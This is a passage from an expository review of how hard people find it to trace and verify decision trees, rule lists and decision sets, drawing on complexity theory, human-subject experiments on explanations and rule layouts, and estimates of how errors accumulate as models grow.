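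The number of symbols is also a poor measure of how much a reader has to consider. If a robot can move in four directions or stay put, it has 5^30, or about 10^21, possible sequences of moves over 30 steps. Adding a condition with AND makes a formula longer but cannot increase the number of routes it allows. The formula "F[0,30] (at flag)" is short and allows every route that reaches the flag in time, yet a reader can reject it at once because it does not mention the guard. The longer version, which protects the robot for only ten steps, is easier to approve by mistake. Two specifications of the same length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. With only 60 cases in the capture-the-flag experiment, such differences could hide a real effect of size.

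The results show that people can misjudge what even a short specification allows. Everything participants judged in the capture-the-flag experiment had fewer than 50 symbols, and Siu and colleagues point out that almost any real mobile robot would need longer rules.

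## Why is checking a whole model harder than tracing one prediction?

A person can trace one applicant through a tree by following a single path, but may have to follow every path to answer a question about all applicants. Each extra level of questions can double the number of paths.

### How paths and inputs multiply

In a full tree of depth d, every path has d questions and there are 2^d leaves.

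| Depth | Questions on one path | Leaves | Time to trace one case to every leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 5 hours |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 7 months without a break |

The times are based on 18 seconds per case, about how long people took to classify an animal in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues. Paths in that survey had at most seven questions, so cases in the deeper trees would probably take longer.

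The number of possible inputs grows in the same way. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n combinations of values, so trying them all takes 2^n steps, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. A rule set with 20 features may fit on half a page and still have over a million possible inputs. (Income can take many more than two values, but a model with a single income threshold treats all incomes above it alike.)

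Someone checking a tree has to look at every leaf but not at every input, and many trees have far fewer leaves than inputs. In a tree with 20 yes-or-no features, for example, a leaf reached after three questions covers 2^17 = 131,072 inputs, because the other 17 features make no difference there.

### All sixteen kinds of applicant

The loan policy depends on four yes-or-no facts, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of applicant. Five of them get a loan:

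| Debt above 40 | Income above 30 | Employed | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

This list makes questions about the whole model easy to answer. For example, nobody on it lacks both a job and a guarantor, so the policy never grants a loan to such a person. Producing the list is hard, because a policy that used 20 facts would require considering about a million combinations of them.

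A reader can also use the tree to count the five kinds of applicant who get a loan, without listing all 16. Three leaves grant a loan, two at depth 3 and one at depth 4. A leaf at depth 3 does not test one fact, so it covers two kinds of applicant, while a leaf at depth 4 covers one. Each applicant reaches only one leaf, so the reader can add 2 + 2 + 1.

Adding up the kinds of applicant each rule covers doesn't work for the decision set. Its first rule covers two kinds and its second covers four, but both cover the well-paid employee with a guarantor, so the total is five, not six. The reader has to find this overlap and subtract it. Two rules have only one possible overlap, but 20 rules have 190 pairs that might overlap, and over a million possible overlaps if groups of three or more rules count as well.

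### How new rules can disable an old one

Suppose the lender becomes more cautious and considers adding two rules to the rule list, straight after the debt rule:

- Else, if the applicant has no job, refuse.
- Else, if income is 30 or less, refuse.

The rest of the list stays the same, including the guarantor rule.

| New rules added | Who gets a loan under the guarantor rule | Kinds of applicant who get a loan |
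| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | People with a guarantor and low debt who lack a job, a high income or both | 5 |
| Job rule only | People with a guarantor, low debt, a job and a low income | 3 |
| Income rule only | People with a guarantor, low debt, a high income and no job | 3 |
| Both | Nobody | 2 |

The guarantor rule would still apply to some applicants if only one of the new rules were added, but with both it applies to none. Anyone who gets past both new rules has a job and a high income, and the next rule already grants that person a loan. The guarantor rule is still on the page and reads as though a guarantor could help.

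A reader has to combine three earlier rules to see the problem, because comparing the guarantor rule with each earlier rule in turn would not reveal it. But tracing one applicant is hardly any harder than before, since there are at most two more lines to read.

In the decision set, where every rule grants a loan, a new rule can only add borrowers. A reader can check whether it approves anyone it shouldn't by looking at that rule alone. But the lender cannot tighten the policy by adding a rule. To require a job, for instance, the lender would have to add that condition to every rule that lacks it.

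### What makes a question hard for a computer

Computer scientists treat a question as easy if a program can answer it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If the steps grow with the square of the size, doubling the model quadruples the work. The work of trying every input grows much faster, doubling with each extra feature.

Suppose every rule in a large decision set grants a loan, and applicants who match no rule are refused. Given one refused applicant, a clerk can quickly confirm the refusal by tracing the case, but deciding whether the set can refuse anyone at all is NP-complete. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes NP as the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has an efficient proof, as the refused applicant provides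 here. NP-complete questions are among the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP.

The opposite question is whether the set grants a loan to everyone. One refused applicant proves "no", but nobody knows how to give a short proof of "yes" for every rule set where it is true. Questions with efficient proofs of "no" form the class coNP, and the hardest of them, including this one, are coNP-complete.

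It is hard to find a refused applicant because the applicant has to fail every rule. Missing any one condition is enough to fail a rule, so the ways of failing multiply, as with late rules in a rule list. Twenty rules with three conditions each give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Many will be impossible, because failing a condition in one rule may require having a job and failing a condition in another may require not having one.

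If no rule has more than three conditions, this search is known as 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, calls it "the prototypical NP-complete problem" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

The post reports that the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about 3-SAT, is false. Under this hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of yes-or-no features and c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which can also count the solutions.

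The new methods do not make 3-SAT easy. Fortnow gives the exponent in OpenAI's method as a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

With a million features and logarithms to base 2, this is about 0.97n before multiplying by the constant, so the advantage over 2^n appears only for enormous models. Cook describes an older method, from 1985, that takes roughly 1.618^n steps, or about 15,000 instead of a million for 20 features. Whether any method takes polynomial time is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. The NP-completeness results still stand, and "hard" below means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

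### Easy and hard questions by type of model

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms of logical formula by which questions a computer can answer about each in polynomial time. One of these forms has the same structure as the lender's decision set. Later work added decision trees and rule lists to the comparison.

| Question | Tree | Decision set | Rule list |
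| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model ever grant a loan? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Can it ever refuse one? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| How many kinds of applicant get a loan? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Do two models give the same output for everyone? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that flips one applicant's output? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Which facts fix one applicant's output, with none to spare? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
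| What is the *smallest* set of facts that fixes it? | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A decision set can grant a loan if at least one of its rules has conditions that don't contradict each other, which is easy to check. That check is not enough for a rule list, because earlier rules may block every granting rule, as the lender's two new rules blocked the guarantor rule.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied nine questions and found all of them easy for trees and none easy for decision sets or rule lists. This is consistent with the first row of the table because they counted a question as easy only if a computer can answer it quickly for both outputs, and for decision sets it can't do so when the output is a refusal.

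One of the nine questions is whether a feature always moves the output in the expected direction. For example, if a lender grants a loan to someone with a low income, it should not refuse the same person at a higher income. A program is guaranteed to check this in reasonable time for a tree with thousands of leaves, but not for a decision set.

A program can compare two trees by pairing each leaf of one with each leaf of the other. The trees disagree about someone exactly when the two leaves in some pair have different outputs and one applicant could reach both. Two trees with 1,024 leaves each have about a million pairs, which a computer can check in moments. The same comparison may be harder for diagrams in which branches can merge again, since Darwiche and Marquis knew of no guaranteed polynomial-time method for them.

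Most of these questions are harder to answer for other models than for trees. Darwiche and Marquis studied eight questions, including whether a formula can ever be true, and found all of them hard for formulas with unrestricted nesting. Audemard and colleagues found all nine of theirs hard for random forests and neural networks. In their 2026 survey of counterfactual explanations, Artelt and colleagues report that finding the smallest change is hard for combinations of models and for most single models, with trees among the exceptions. They also prove that even coming close to the smallest change is hard in several cases. Existing programs usually find a change that works but don't guarantee that it is the smallest, so a refused applicant who follows their advice may do more than necessary.

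### Why trees do so well

A tree is easy to check partly because it lists the cases separately, but this can make it very large. For example, ten granting rules with two conditions each and no features in common contain only 20 conditions, but an applicant can fail every rule by exactly one condition in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. In a tree for the same policy, every path to a refusal must include a failed condition from each rule, since otherwise the applicant might still qualify under one of them. Each of the 1,024 ways therefore needs its own leaf.

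Checking a tree takes time polynomial in the tree's own size, and someone who converts a decision set into a tree to make it easier to check may end up with a model a hundred times as long. Allowing branches to merge would help with this policy but not in general. Darwiche and Marquis report that some decision sets require enormous diagrams even when branches can merge.

### The smallest set of facts that fixes an output

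Suppose an applicant has low debt, a high income, a job and a guarantor. The loan tree tests debt, income and employment, then grants the loan. None of these three facts is redundant, because any two of them without the third would leave a refusal possible. But low debt and a guarantor are enough to ensure approval, and the tree never tests whether this applicant has a guarantor. So even a path without redundant tests may not give the shortest explanation.

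A program can find an explanation with no unnecessary facts by starting with all four and dropping each one in turn if the remaining facts still determine the output. In a tree, it can check this by looking through the leaves. If it drops the guarantor first, it ends up with the three facts on the path, but if it drops income first, it finds the shorter explanation. To be sure of finding the shortest, it may have to try a huge number of combinations. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete even for trees.

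Testing even a single explanation is hard with decision sets. Suppose one rule grants a loan to people with a guarantor and a job, and another to people with a guarantor and no job. A guarantor alone is enough to get the loan, although both rules also include a condition about employment. In a larger set, it may take dozens of rules together to cover every case.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this difficulty to determining whether a model gives everyone the same output. Explaining why a decision set granted one applicant a loan depends on how it treats other applicants. The explanation needs no facts about the applicant if the set grants everyone a loan, but at least one if it would refuse anyone. A fast method for finding explanations with no unnecessary facts would therefore also quickly determine whether the set can refuse anyone,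 which is an NP-complete problem.

Weighted sums behave differently. The loan policy can be written as a points system:

- 3 points for a debt of 40 or less
- 2 points for a guarantor
- 1 point for an income above 30
- 1 point for a job

Applicants with at least 5 points get a loan, which matches the original policy for all 16 kinds of applicant. To explain a loan to someone with all 7 points, a reader adds up the facts worth the most points until the total reaches 5, which again gives the low debt and the guarantor. Barceló and colleagues show that this approach always finds the smallest explanation, so this question is easier for weighted sums than for trees. Counting is easier for trees. It is hard for weighted sums in general, although a computer can do it efficiently when the points are small whole numbers or an approximate answer is enough.

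### When short explanations limit the whole model

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) proved in *Interpretable DNFs* that short explanations for single cases also limit how many explanations are needed to cover the whole model. If every output of a model with yes-or-no features has an explanation of at most k facts, then 2 × k^k explanations are enough to cover all possible inputs, however many features there are.

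The loan policy never needs more than three facts, so the limit is 2 × 27 = 54 explanations. In fact five are enough:

- Grant: low debt and a guarantor.
- Grant: low debt, a high income and a job.
- Refuse: high debt.
- Refuse: no guarantor and a low income.
- Refuse: no guarantor and no job.

Someone who knows these five lines can answer any question about who gets a loan. But the limit rises quickly, to 6,250 explanations for k = 5 and about 1.6 million for k = 7.

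Explaining one prediction from a decision tree of depth k never takes more than k facts. Cooper and colleagues point out that for rule lists, random forests, weighted sums and neural networks, the number of facts needed may grow with the number of features. Decision sets have the same problem with refusals. Two facts are enough to explain any loan approved by the ten-rule set above, but explaining a refusal takes at least ten, one for each rule the applicant failed. Refused applicants are also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

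### What computational difficulty means for people

The hardness results describe the worst case as models grow. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that their measure determines how interpretable a model is to a person. A small model of any type can be easy to check. The loan policy has 16 kinds of applicant, so a clerk could check them all in a few minutes.

Some large models are easy to check too. In the loan set, lower debt, higher income, a job and a guarantor can only help an applicant. To find out whether the set can refuse anyone, a reader needs to trace only the applicant with the worst value of every feature. If that person gets a loan, so does everyone else. The same check would work with 5,000 rules, as long as every condition favours the better value of a feature. Even one rule that requires a *low* income would make the check unreliable.

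A question that is easy for a computer can still be hard for a person. A program can reliably search 1,024 leaves, while students made many mistakes on questions that involved several leaves of trees with at most 11 leaves. But a tree does let people divide the work. To confirm that nobody without a job or a guarantor gets a loan, a reader can check that the path to each of the three leaves that grant one requires a job or a guarantor. Each check resembles tracing a single case, and several people could share the leaves. With a decision set, someone looking for a refused applicant cannot divide the work by rule, because the way the applicant fails one rule restricts how they can fail the others.

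Mistakes still add up across leaves, as they do along a path. Readers who misjudge one leaf in a hundred should expect to get about ten of 1,024 leaves wrong, however they divide the work.

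## Can better names, structure or layout make larger models usable?

A better layout saves people a lot of time, and some formats help them predict more accurately what a model will do. Naming the parts of a model can make it much shorter, but experiments have not clearly shown that this makes it easier to use. Most of these experiments used models with 20 rules or fewer.

### When a name saves work

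Suppose the lender's policy grows and many of its rules require an income above 30 and a job. The lender can define "steady earner" once and use the name in each of those rules. Writing out a group of m conditions in n rules takes m × n conditions. Naming the group takes m + n, because the definition has m conditions and each rule mentions the name once. For a group of two conditions, naming makes the policy longer if one rule uses it (three conditions instead of two), makes no difference if two rules use it, and cuts 40 conditions to 22 if 20 rules use it.

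The name also saves work for someone tracing an applicant through the model, because they can decide once whether the applicant is a steady earner and reuse the answer. But they have to find the definition and learn it.

Dividing a model into parts helps most when a case needs only a few of them. For example, a policy might have one main part that refers to five others, each of which refers to five more. With five rules in each part, it would have 31 parts and 155 rules. A reader would need at most 15 rules for a case that involves only one part at each level, but a case that involves every part would require reading all 155 and looking up 30 names. In the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, every question required all the named concepts, which may be one reason names slowed people down.

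Names can also get in the way of questions about the whole model, because they hide the features that different parts share. Suppose a rule list begins like this:

1. If the applicant is not a steady earner, refuse.
2. Else, if income is 30 or less and the applicant has a guarantor, grant.

Rule 2 can never apply, but a reader can see this only by looking up what "steady earner" means.

### Family trees with and without "parent"

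In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested how named parts affect people's understanding of logic programs, which are sets of rules about relations between things. One rule might read "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y". A program that uses only "father" and "mother" needs four such rules to define a grandparent. If it first defines "parent", it needs one rule for grandparents and two for parents. Adding an intermediate concept like "parent" is called predicate invention.

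| Relation | Rules without "parent" | Rules with "parent" | Conditions without | Conditions with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The saving grows quickly with the number of generations. A relation that goes back ten generations takes 2^10 = 1,024 rules without "parent" and still only three with it.

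The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of the programs. They answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation held between two particular people. The programs used labels such as "p1" and "p" in place of the word "parent" and the names of the relations. For some students, meaningless labels also replaced "father" and "mother".

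*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports one gain from the added concept. On the great-grandparent program, students who saw only meaningless labels and had to say what the program meant after answering the questions got about 1.6 more questions right out of seven with the concept. The result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and with 16 combinations of program, labels and question order, chance could easily produce one like it. Schmid and colleagues nonetheless concluded that people understand programs better when new concepts make them more compact, but Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the experiment as failing to confirm that structure helps.

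The grandfather programs are also a poor test, because the two versions printed in the paper define different relations. Both cover a father's father, but the version without "parent" also covers a mother's father, while the version with it covers a father's mother instead. The mistake is easy to overlook because every line looks reasonable.

There is better evidence that people look for meaningful names. Students who could say what a program meant answered significantly more questions correctly. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some made up names and wrote them next to the labels before answering, without being asked. However, the correlation between naming a program and answering correctly does not show that names caused the higher scores, because a student who understands a program will be better at both.

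In a second experiment, 43 students worked with a made-up chemistry problem that had the same structure as the grandparent program. About half first tried to find the rule from examples, which was too hard. But once the students saw the rules a computer had learned from the same examples, they could apply them correctly. So people can use rules they could not have discovered, at least when there are only a few rules.

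### When an explanation does harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learned rules can also make people worse at a task. It compared people who studied examples with an explanation to people who studied the examples alone. The paper calls an explanation beneficial if the first group then does better on new problems than the second, and harmful if the first group does worse.

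The researchers proposed that explanations help only within a "cognitive window", which has two limits:

- An explanation does harm if it is too complex for people to learn.
- An explanation brings no benefit unless using it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by how many different programs of the same size a learner might have to consider. In their experiment, the computer built its rules from two basic concepts and four templates, with at most two conditions per rule. The number of possible programs with n rules is then

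4^n × 2^(3n) = 32^n

which is 1,024 for two rules, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven. For the second limit, they estimate mental work by running a program and counting the symbols it handles.

Participants played the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands, and win by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. The researchers disguised the game because most people already play noughts and crosses well. Their three earlier trials with the undisguised game had found no consistent effect.

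Everyone learned that a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is still empty. The explanations used this concept. The rule for winning in two moves was to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A player who knows this rule doesn't have to think through the opponent's replies.

The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, half of whom received explanations during training.

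| Task | Rules in the strategy | Effect of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win in one move | 1 | No detectable effect |
| Win in two moves | 2 | Better than studying examples alone |
| Win in three moves | 7 | Scores fell after the explanation |

The pattern fits the proposed window. The rule for winning in one move is to make a winning move, which saves no work. The rule for winning in two moves is short and saves a lot of work. The strategy for winning in three moves also saves work, but it was apparently too long to learn. The researchers think people did worse because they learned only part of it.

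However, this is weak evidence for a general limit. The experiment included no strategy with three to six rules, so it cannot show where harm begins. Ai and colleagues also set each group's limit partly from what its members could write about their strategies afterwards, so they did not predict it in advance. The online group rarely described more than two rules' worth, and a group of students described about four. The student group had only 13 members, too few to show whether the explanations affected them.

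The participants also had to play without the explanation in front of them, so the window concerns what people can learn and remember. Someone who could keep all seven rules in view might do better.

### Explanations written by language models

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can turn logic programs into useful explanations. The programs set out how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out the most possibilities. Some language models described the code, others combined the descriptions into an explanation, and a third group scored the results. Human experts then chose from the highest-scoring quarter.

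The experts were needed because, for one of the three lessons, several explanations scored highly even though they ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a serious mistake. Someone who relied on the scores alone could have taught people the wrong method.

The 144 participants learned from examples alone, examples with the language models' explanations, or examples with short explanations by experts. They then chose tests for new circuits and for two similar problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems.

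The researchers also analyzed the 56 people who did well on their first test question separately. With circuits, the experts' explanations helped these people considerably, but the language models' explanations did not. This analysis was exploratory, the groups were small, and one question is a weak measure of ability, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding. If the finding holds, the reason may be that the experts gave only the main rule, while the language models wrote long explanations.

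The language models had scored their own long explanations higher than the short templates that taught people successfully in earlier studies, so their scores were a poor guide to what helps people learn. The explanations came from models available in early 2025, and current models may write better ones. The experiment tested teaching, so it does not show whether a language model could help someone by answering questions about a large rule set they have open.

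### Rules in columns

In a typical list of rules, a condition about income may come first in one rule and third in the next, so someone looking for all the rules about income has to read every line. The decision tables that Huysmans and colleagues tested avoid this by giving each feature its own column.

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, measured how much this helps. They showed 338 people 18 rules that used eight features to predict the risk of a disease, with at most three conditions per rule. The researchers renamed the features after minerals because the original names were health measures such as age, and people in a pilot study could guess the answers from what they already knew.

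Some people saw the rules as ordinary text, and others saw them in columns with the values shown as text, small coloured diagrams or both. In one task, they had to find the most common prediction among rules that matched a person with, for example, high calcium. In the other, they had to find the most common value of a mineral among rules that made a certain prediction.

| Task | Time with ordinary text | Time saved by columns | Change in accuracy |
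| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the most common prediction | About 40 s | 18 to 19 s | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Find the most common value | About 40 s | 7 to 11 s | Between 2 points lower and 1 point higher |

Most of the time saved came from the columns. Replacing the text in the columns with diagrams saved only one more second on the first task and four more on the second.

Accuracy on the first task was close to 100 percent with every layout, so it had little room to rise. The researchers chose tasks that would show differences in speed. Layout might improve accuracy on harder questions or under a time limit. The tasks also required people to compare rules, not to work out the model's output for a complete case (forward simulation), so the results do not show how much columns help with that.

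The best format depends on the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reviews two older comparisons that favored different formats. In one, people followed conditional logic better with trees than with tables. In the other, indented text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for a particular action.

### Interactive displays

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a tool that gives each rule a row and each feature a column. Users can click on a condition to see the data behind it, filter the rules, or enter a case and see which rule applies. Nine people, six of them computer science graduate students, used it to study a list of 20 rules that imitated a neural network for predicting diabetes. After a tutorial and some practice, they answered 120 of 126 questions and sub-questions correctly. They correctly predicted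 the network's output for a patient all 18 times they were asked.

These scores show that trained users can read the display, but not that it works better than a plain list, because nobody was tested with a plain list. Some of the mistakes came from people misreading "29 < x" in the answer options as "x < 29".

Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, combined columns with a tree. Each level of the tree adds a condition, and all conditions on the same feature appear in the same column. In a test with 24 students with machine learning experience, 233 of 240 answers were correct, but again the researchers did not test another layout for comparison. They also watched seven data specialists at a bank use the full tool to explore a model of loan defaults. The specialists could find the rules and features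 they were looking for, sometimes by filtering, but the researchers did not score their conclusions.

### A tree, a program or a paragraph

The 231-person test of trees and text mentioned earlier provides better evidence that format can affect accuracy. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes it in more detail. Participants watched short videos of a simulated car on a highway and predicted what it would do next. They made four predictions without an explanation, then made the same four again with one. The explanation was a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, ordinary text, or simplified, indented text.

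The study estimated that people with the tree got over one more of four predictions right than people with either text. People with the program also improved more than those with the simplified text, on a score that accounted for their confidence. Of the text versions, the simplified one suited people with little computing experience. Some of them found the program discouraging, and one participant called it "functionally useless".

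People rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, although on average they made worse predictions with it than with either. An organisation that asks its staff which format they prefer may therefore choose one that causes more mistakes. It would learn more by testing them on a few cases in each format.

### Models that do not fit on a screen

The trees in the driving experiment came from a collection in which people could specify at most four levels of questions, and the layout experiment used 18 rules. These results are hard to extend to models with hundreds of rules, partly because columns take up so much space. If no rule has more than three conditions, a table of 18 rules and eight features has at most 54 of its 144 cells filled (38%). With the same limit, a table of 100 rules and 30 features has at most 300 of its 3,000 cells filled (10%). Readers who have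 to scroll also lose the layout's main advantage, which is being able to take in a whole column at once.

RuleMatrix can display more than 100 rules and 30 features, but Ming and colleagues say they have checked its readability only below 60 rules and 20 features. Fürnkranz and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that no learning system could produce deeply structured logic programs for realistic problems, so researchers had no suitable models for testing whether named parts help people.

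Filters make a large model fit on the screen by hiding some rules. RuleMatrix, for example, can hide rules that apply to few cases in the data. This suits someone who wants an overview, but a safety check may depend on those rules because they decide what happens in unusual cases. Filtering by feature is risky when the rules have an order. In the original loan list, a filter for "guarantor" would leave only rule 3 and hide the debt rule that overrides it. A filter for an ordered list should also show the earlier rules that can prevent the selected rule from applying.

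## Can the experiments be turned into a size limit?

The experiments do not support a general size limit. People make more mistakes and take longer as models grow, but how quickly this happens depends on the kind of step, the reader and the time available. No experiment has used a tree or rule set large enough to show where most readers fail. Designers mostly base the limits for their own trees on convention or on what a computer can handle.

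### One measure for three types of model

Slack and colleagues looked for a measure of size that would work for any type of model. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had made a full effort.

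The models classified data with two, three or five features. The data were artificial, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other two models, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for every intermediate result. They then saw a slightly changed input and gave the new output, and could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in.

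| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would get each question right 50 percent of the time and both right 25 percent of the time. People did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models. With the network, their score on the changed input was not significantly better than guessing after a correction for the 28 tests the researchers considered.

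The averages probably combine participants who could do the task with others who guessed. If 54 percent could trace a tree and half of the others guessed right, the score on one question would be 77 percent. The 54 percent and a quarter of the guessers would get both questions right, for a total of 66 percent, compared with the observed 64 percent. If everyone had the same 77 percent chance on each question, only 60 percent would get both right. For logistic regression, the two-group calculation gives about 45 percent and the equal-chance calculation 40 percent, while the observed figure is 46 percent.

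So more of the error seems to come from people who did not know how to do the task than from occasional slips by people who did. (Some models were harder than others, which would affect these figures similarly.) Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants misunderstood the two calculation tasks.

### The figure of 100 operations

The researchers had predicted that a higher operation count would make people slower and less accurate. People did take longer as the count rose, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The other two types of model showed no clear trend in accuracy, perhaps because each covered a narrow range of counts. Those two ranges did not overlap, as Slack and colleagues point out, so the lower scores with networks could come from the larger number of operations or from something else about networks.

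Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and the researchers suggested on this basis that people may struggle with any model that takes more than 100 operations. Since a tree takes three operations for each question and two at the end, solving

3 × depth + 2 = 100

gives a depth of about 33. A tree that split in two at every point down to that depth would have over eight billion leaves. A very lopsided one could have as few as 34, but nothing in the experiment shows how people would do with it, because the figure of 100 comes from networks.

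Slack and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not give people another type of model with a similar number of operations, because it might have been too big to display. They call for further work to find out whether the number of operations or the network itself caused the failures. A shorter 2019 workshop version of the paper leaves out the suggestion.

The count also measures a computer's work, which differs from a person's. The worksheet printed in the paper, for a network with two features, takes a person just under 50 steps of arithmetic and comparison, and with five features it would take about 65. (The text describes a network with one middle layer of three units, but the worksheet has two such layers.) If the largest networks took more than 100 operations by the computer's count, people were failing at tasks that required far fewer steps by hand.

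Time also limited the experiment. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network, and the researchers think participants didn't give up because they feared losing their pay. The researchers had planned to include data with ten features but dropped it after seeing how long people took in pilot studies.

### Why steps are not interchangeable

A limit on the number of steps would count easy and hard steps equally. The worksheet for a logistic regression with five features takes only about 15 steps, but one of them is raising 2.7 to a power, which is much harder than checking whether a number is above a threshold.

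Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated how much different kinds of step add to the difficulty. They studied mathematical formulas, which combine numbers by addition, multiplication, roots, sines and so on. Through their institutes and social media they recruited 334 people, who answered eight multiple-choice questions each. Half of the questions were about a formula's value for given inputs, or its graph. For example, when x is 8 and y is 6.28, the formula

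(5x + 1) / cos(y − 3.14)

has a value close to −41. The other questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its value always stays within some bounds. These resemble whole-model questions because they concern a whole range of inputs.

People also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score from 0 to 100, and then fitted an equation to predict it:

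score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

A formula's size is the number of variables, constants and operations in it. Sines and roots are non-arithmetic operations, and they are nested when one is applied to another, as in the sine of a square root.

Adding another variable to a sum increases the size by two and the number of operations by one, which lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of a square root that is already in the formula lowers it by 8.6, as much as adding nine or ten variables. Negation, which caused so much trouble in the animal survey, may likewise make a rule much harder for people to read while adding little to its length.

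One way to set a size limit is to choose a minimum score and calculate the largest formula that reaches it. The equation predicts that a formula with only arithmetic operations loses about 0.9 points for each one and scores zero at 88 operations, but the formulas in the survey had at most 15, so no data supports the prediction at that size. Scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of 50 can mean that people were always right but only half confident, or that they were fully confident but right half the time.

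The equation also fits the answers only loosely, explaining about half of the variation between 73 groups of similar formulas, with an average error of 26 percent. It combines questions about single values with questions about a formula's behaviour, though experiments with trees and logical formulas found large differences between these kinds of task.

Virgolin and colleagues used the equation to guide a program that searches for accurate formulas. The resulting formulas were often longer than those the program found when it minimised length, but they had fewer sines and similar operations. The researchers judged them to be at least as easy to interpret, but did not test them on people.

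### How small errors add up

Extending the earlier calculation for the loan tree to longer paths and other levels of accuracy is another way to look for a limit. The calculation treats mistakes on different steps as independent.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Longest path with nine in ten traces free of mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 5 steps |
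| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 105 steps |

This calculation cannot supply a limit because its result is very sensitive to accuracy per step, which none of the experiments measured. In the last column, an increase of less than two percentage points in that accuracy lengthens the path about twentyfold. Estimating the accuracy from a final score requires assuming that the model behind the calculation is right.

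Real mistakes are often connected. Someone who reads "<" the wrong way round may do so at every threshold. Readers also differ in accuracy. If half of them get 99.9 percent of steps right and the other half 98 percent, 52 percent of 100-step traces will be free of mistakes. If every reader had the average accuracy, only 35 percent would be. The mixed group does better because nearly all its failures come from the less accurate half. The results of Slack and colleagues suggest that real groups are mixed in this way.

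Studies that record only the output would also miss many mistakes. If people get each step right 99 percent of the time, 63 percent of their 100-step traces will contain a mistake. If the model has two possible outputs and half of the faulty traces reach the right one by luck, people will still give the right output 68 percent of the time.

### How long would 5,000 rules take?

We can do a similar calculation with the response times from the alien experiments. In the later study by Lage and colleagues, each extra rule added about 1.1 seconds. At that rate, a prediction with 5,000 rules would take about 92 minutes, and a clerk could handle five cases in an eight-hour day. At the rate in the same team's earlier study, one case would take about five hours.

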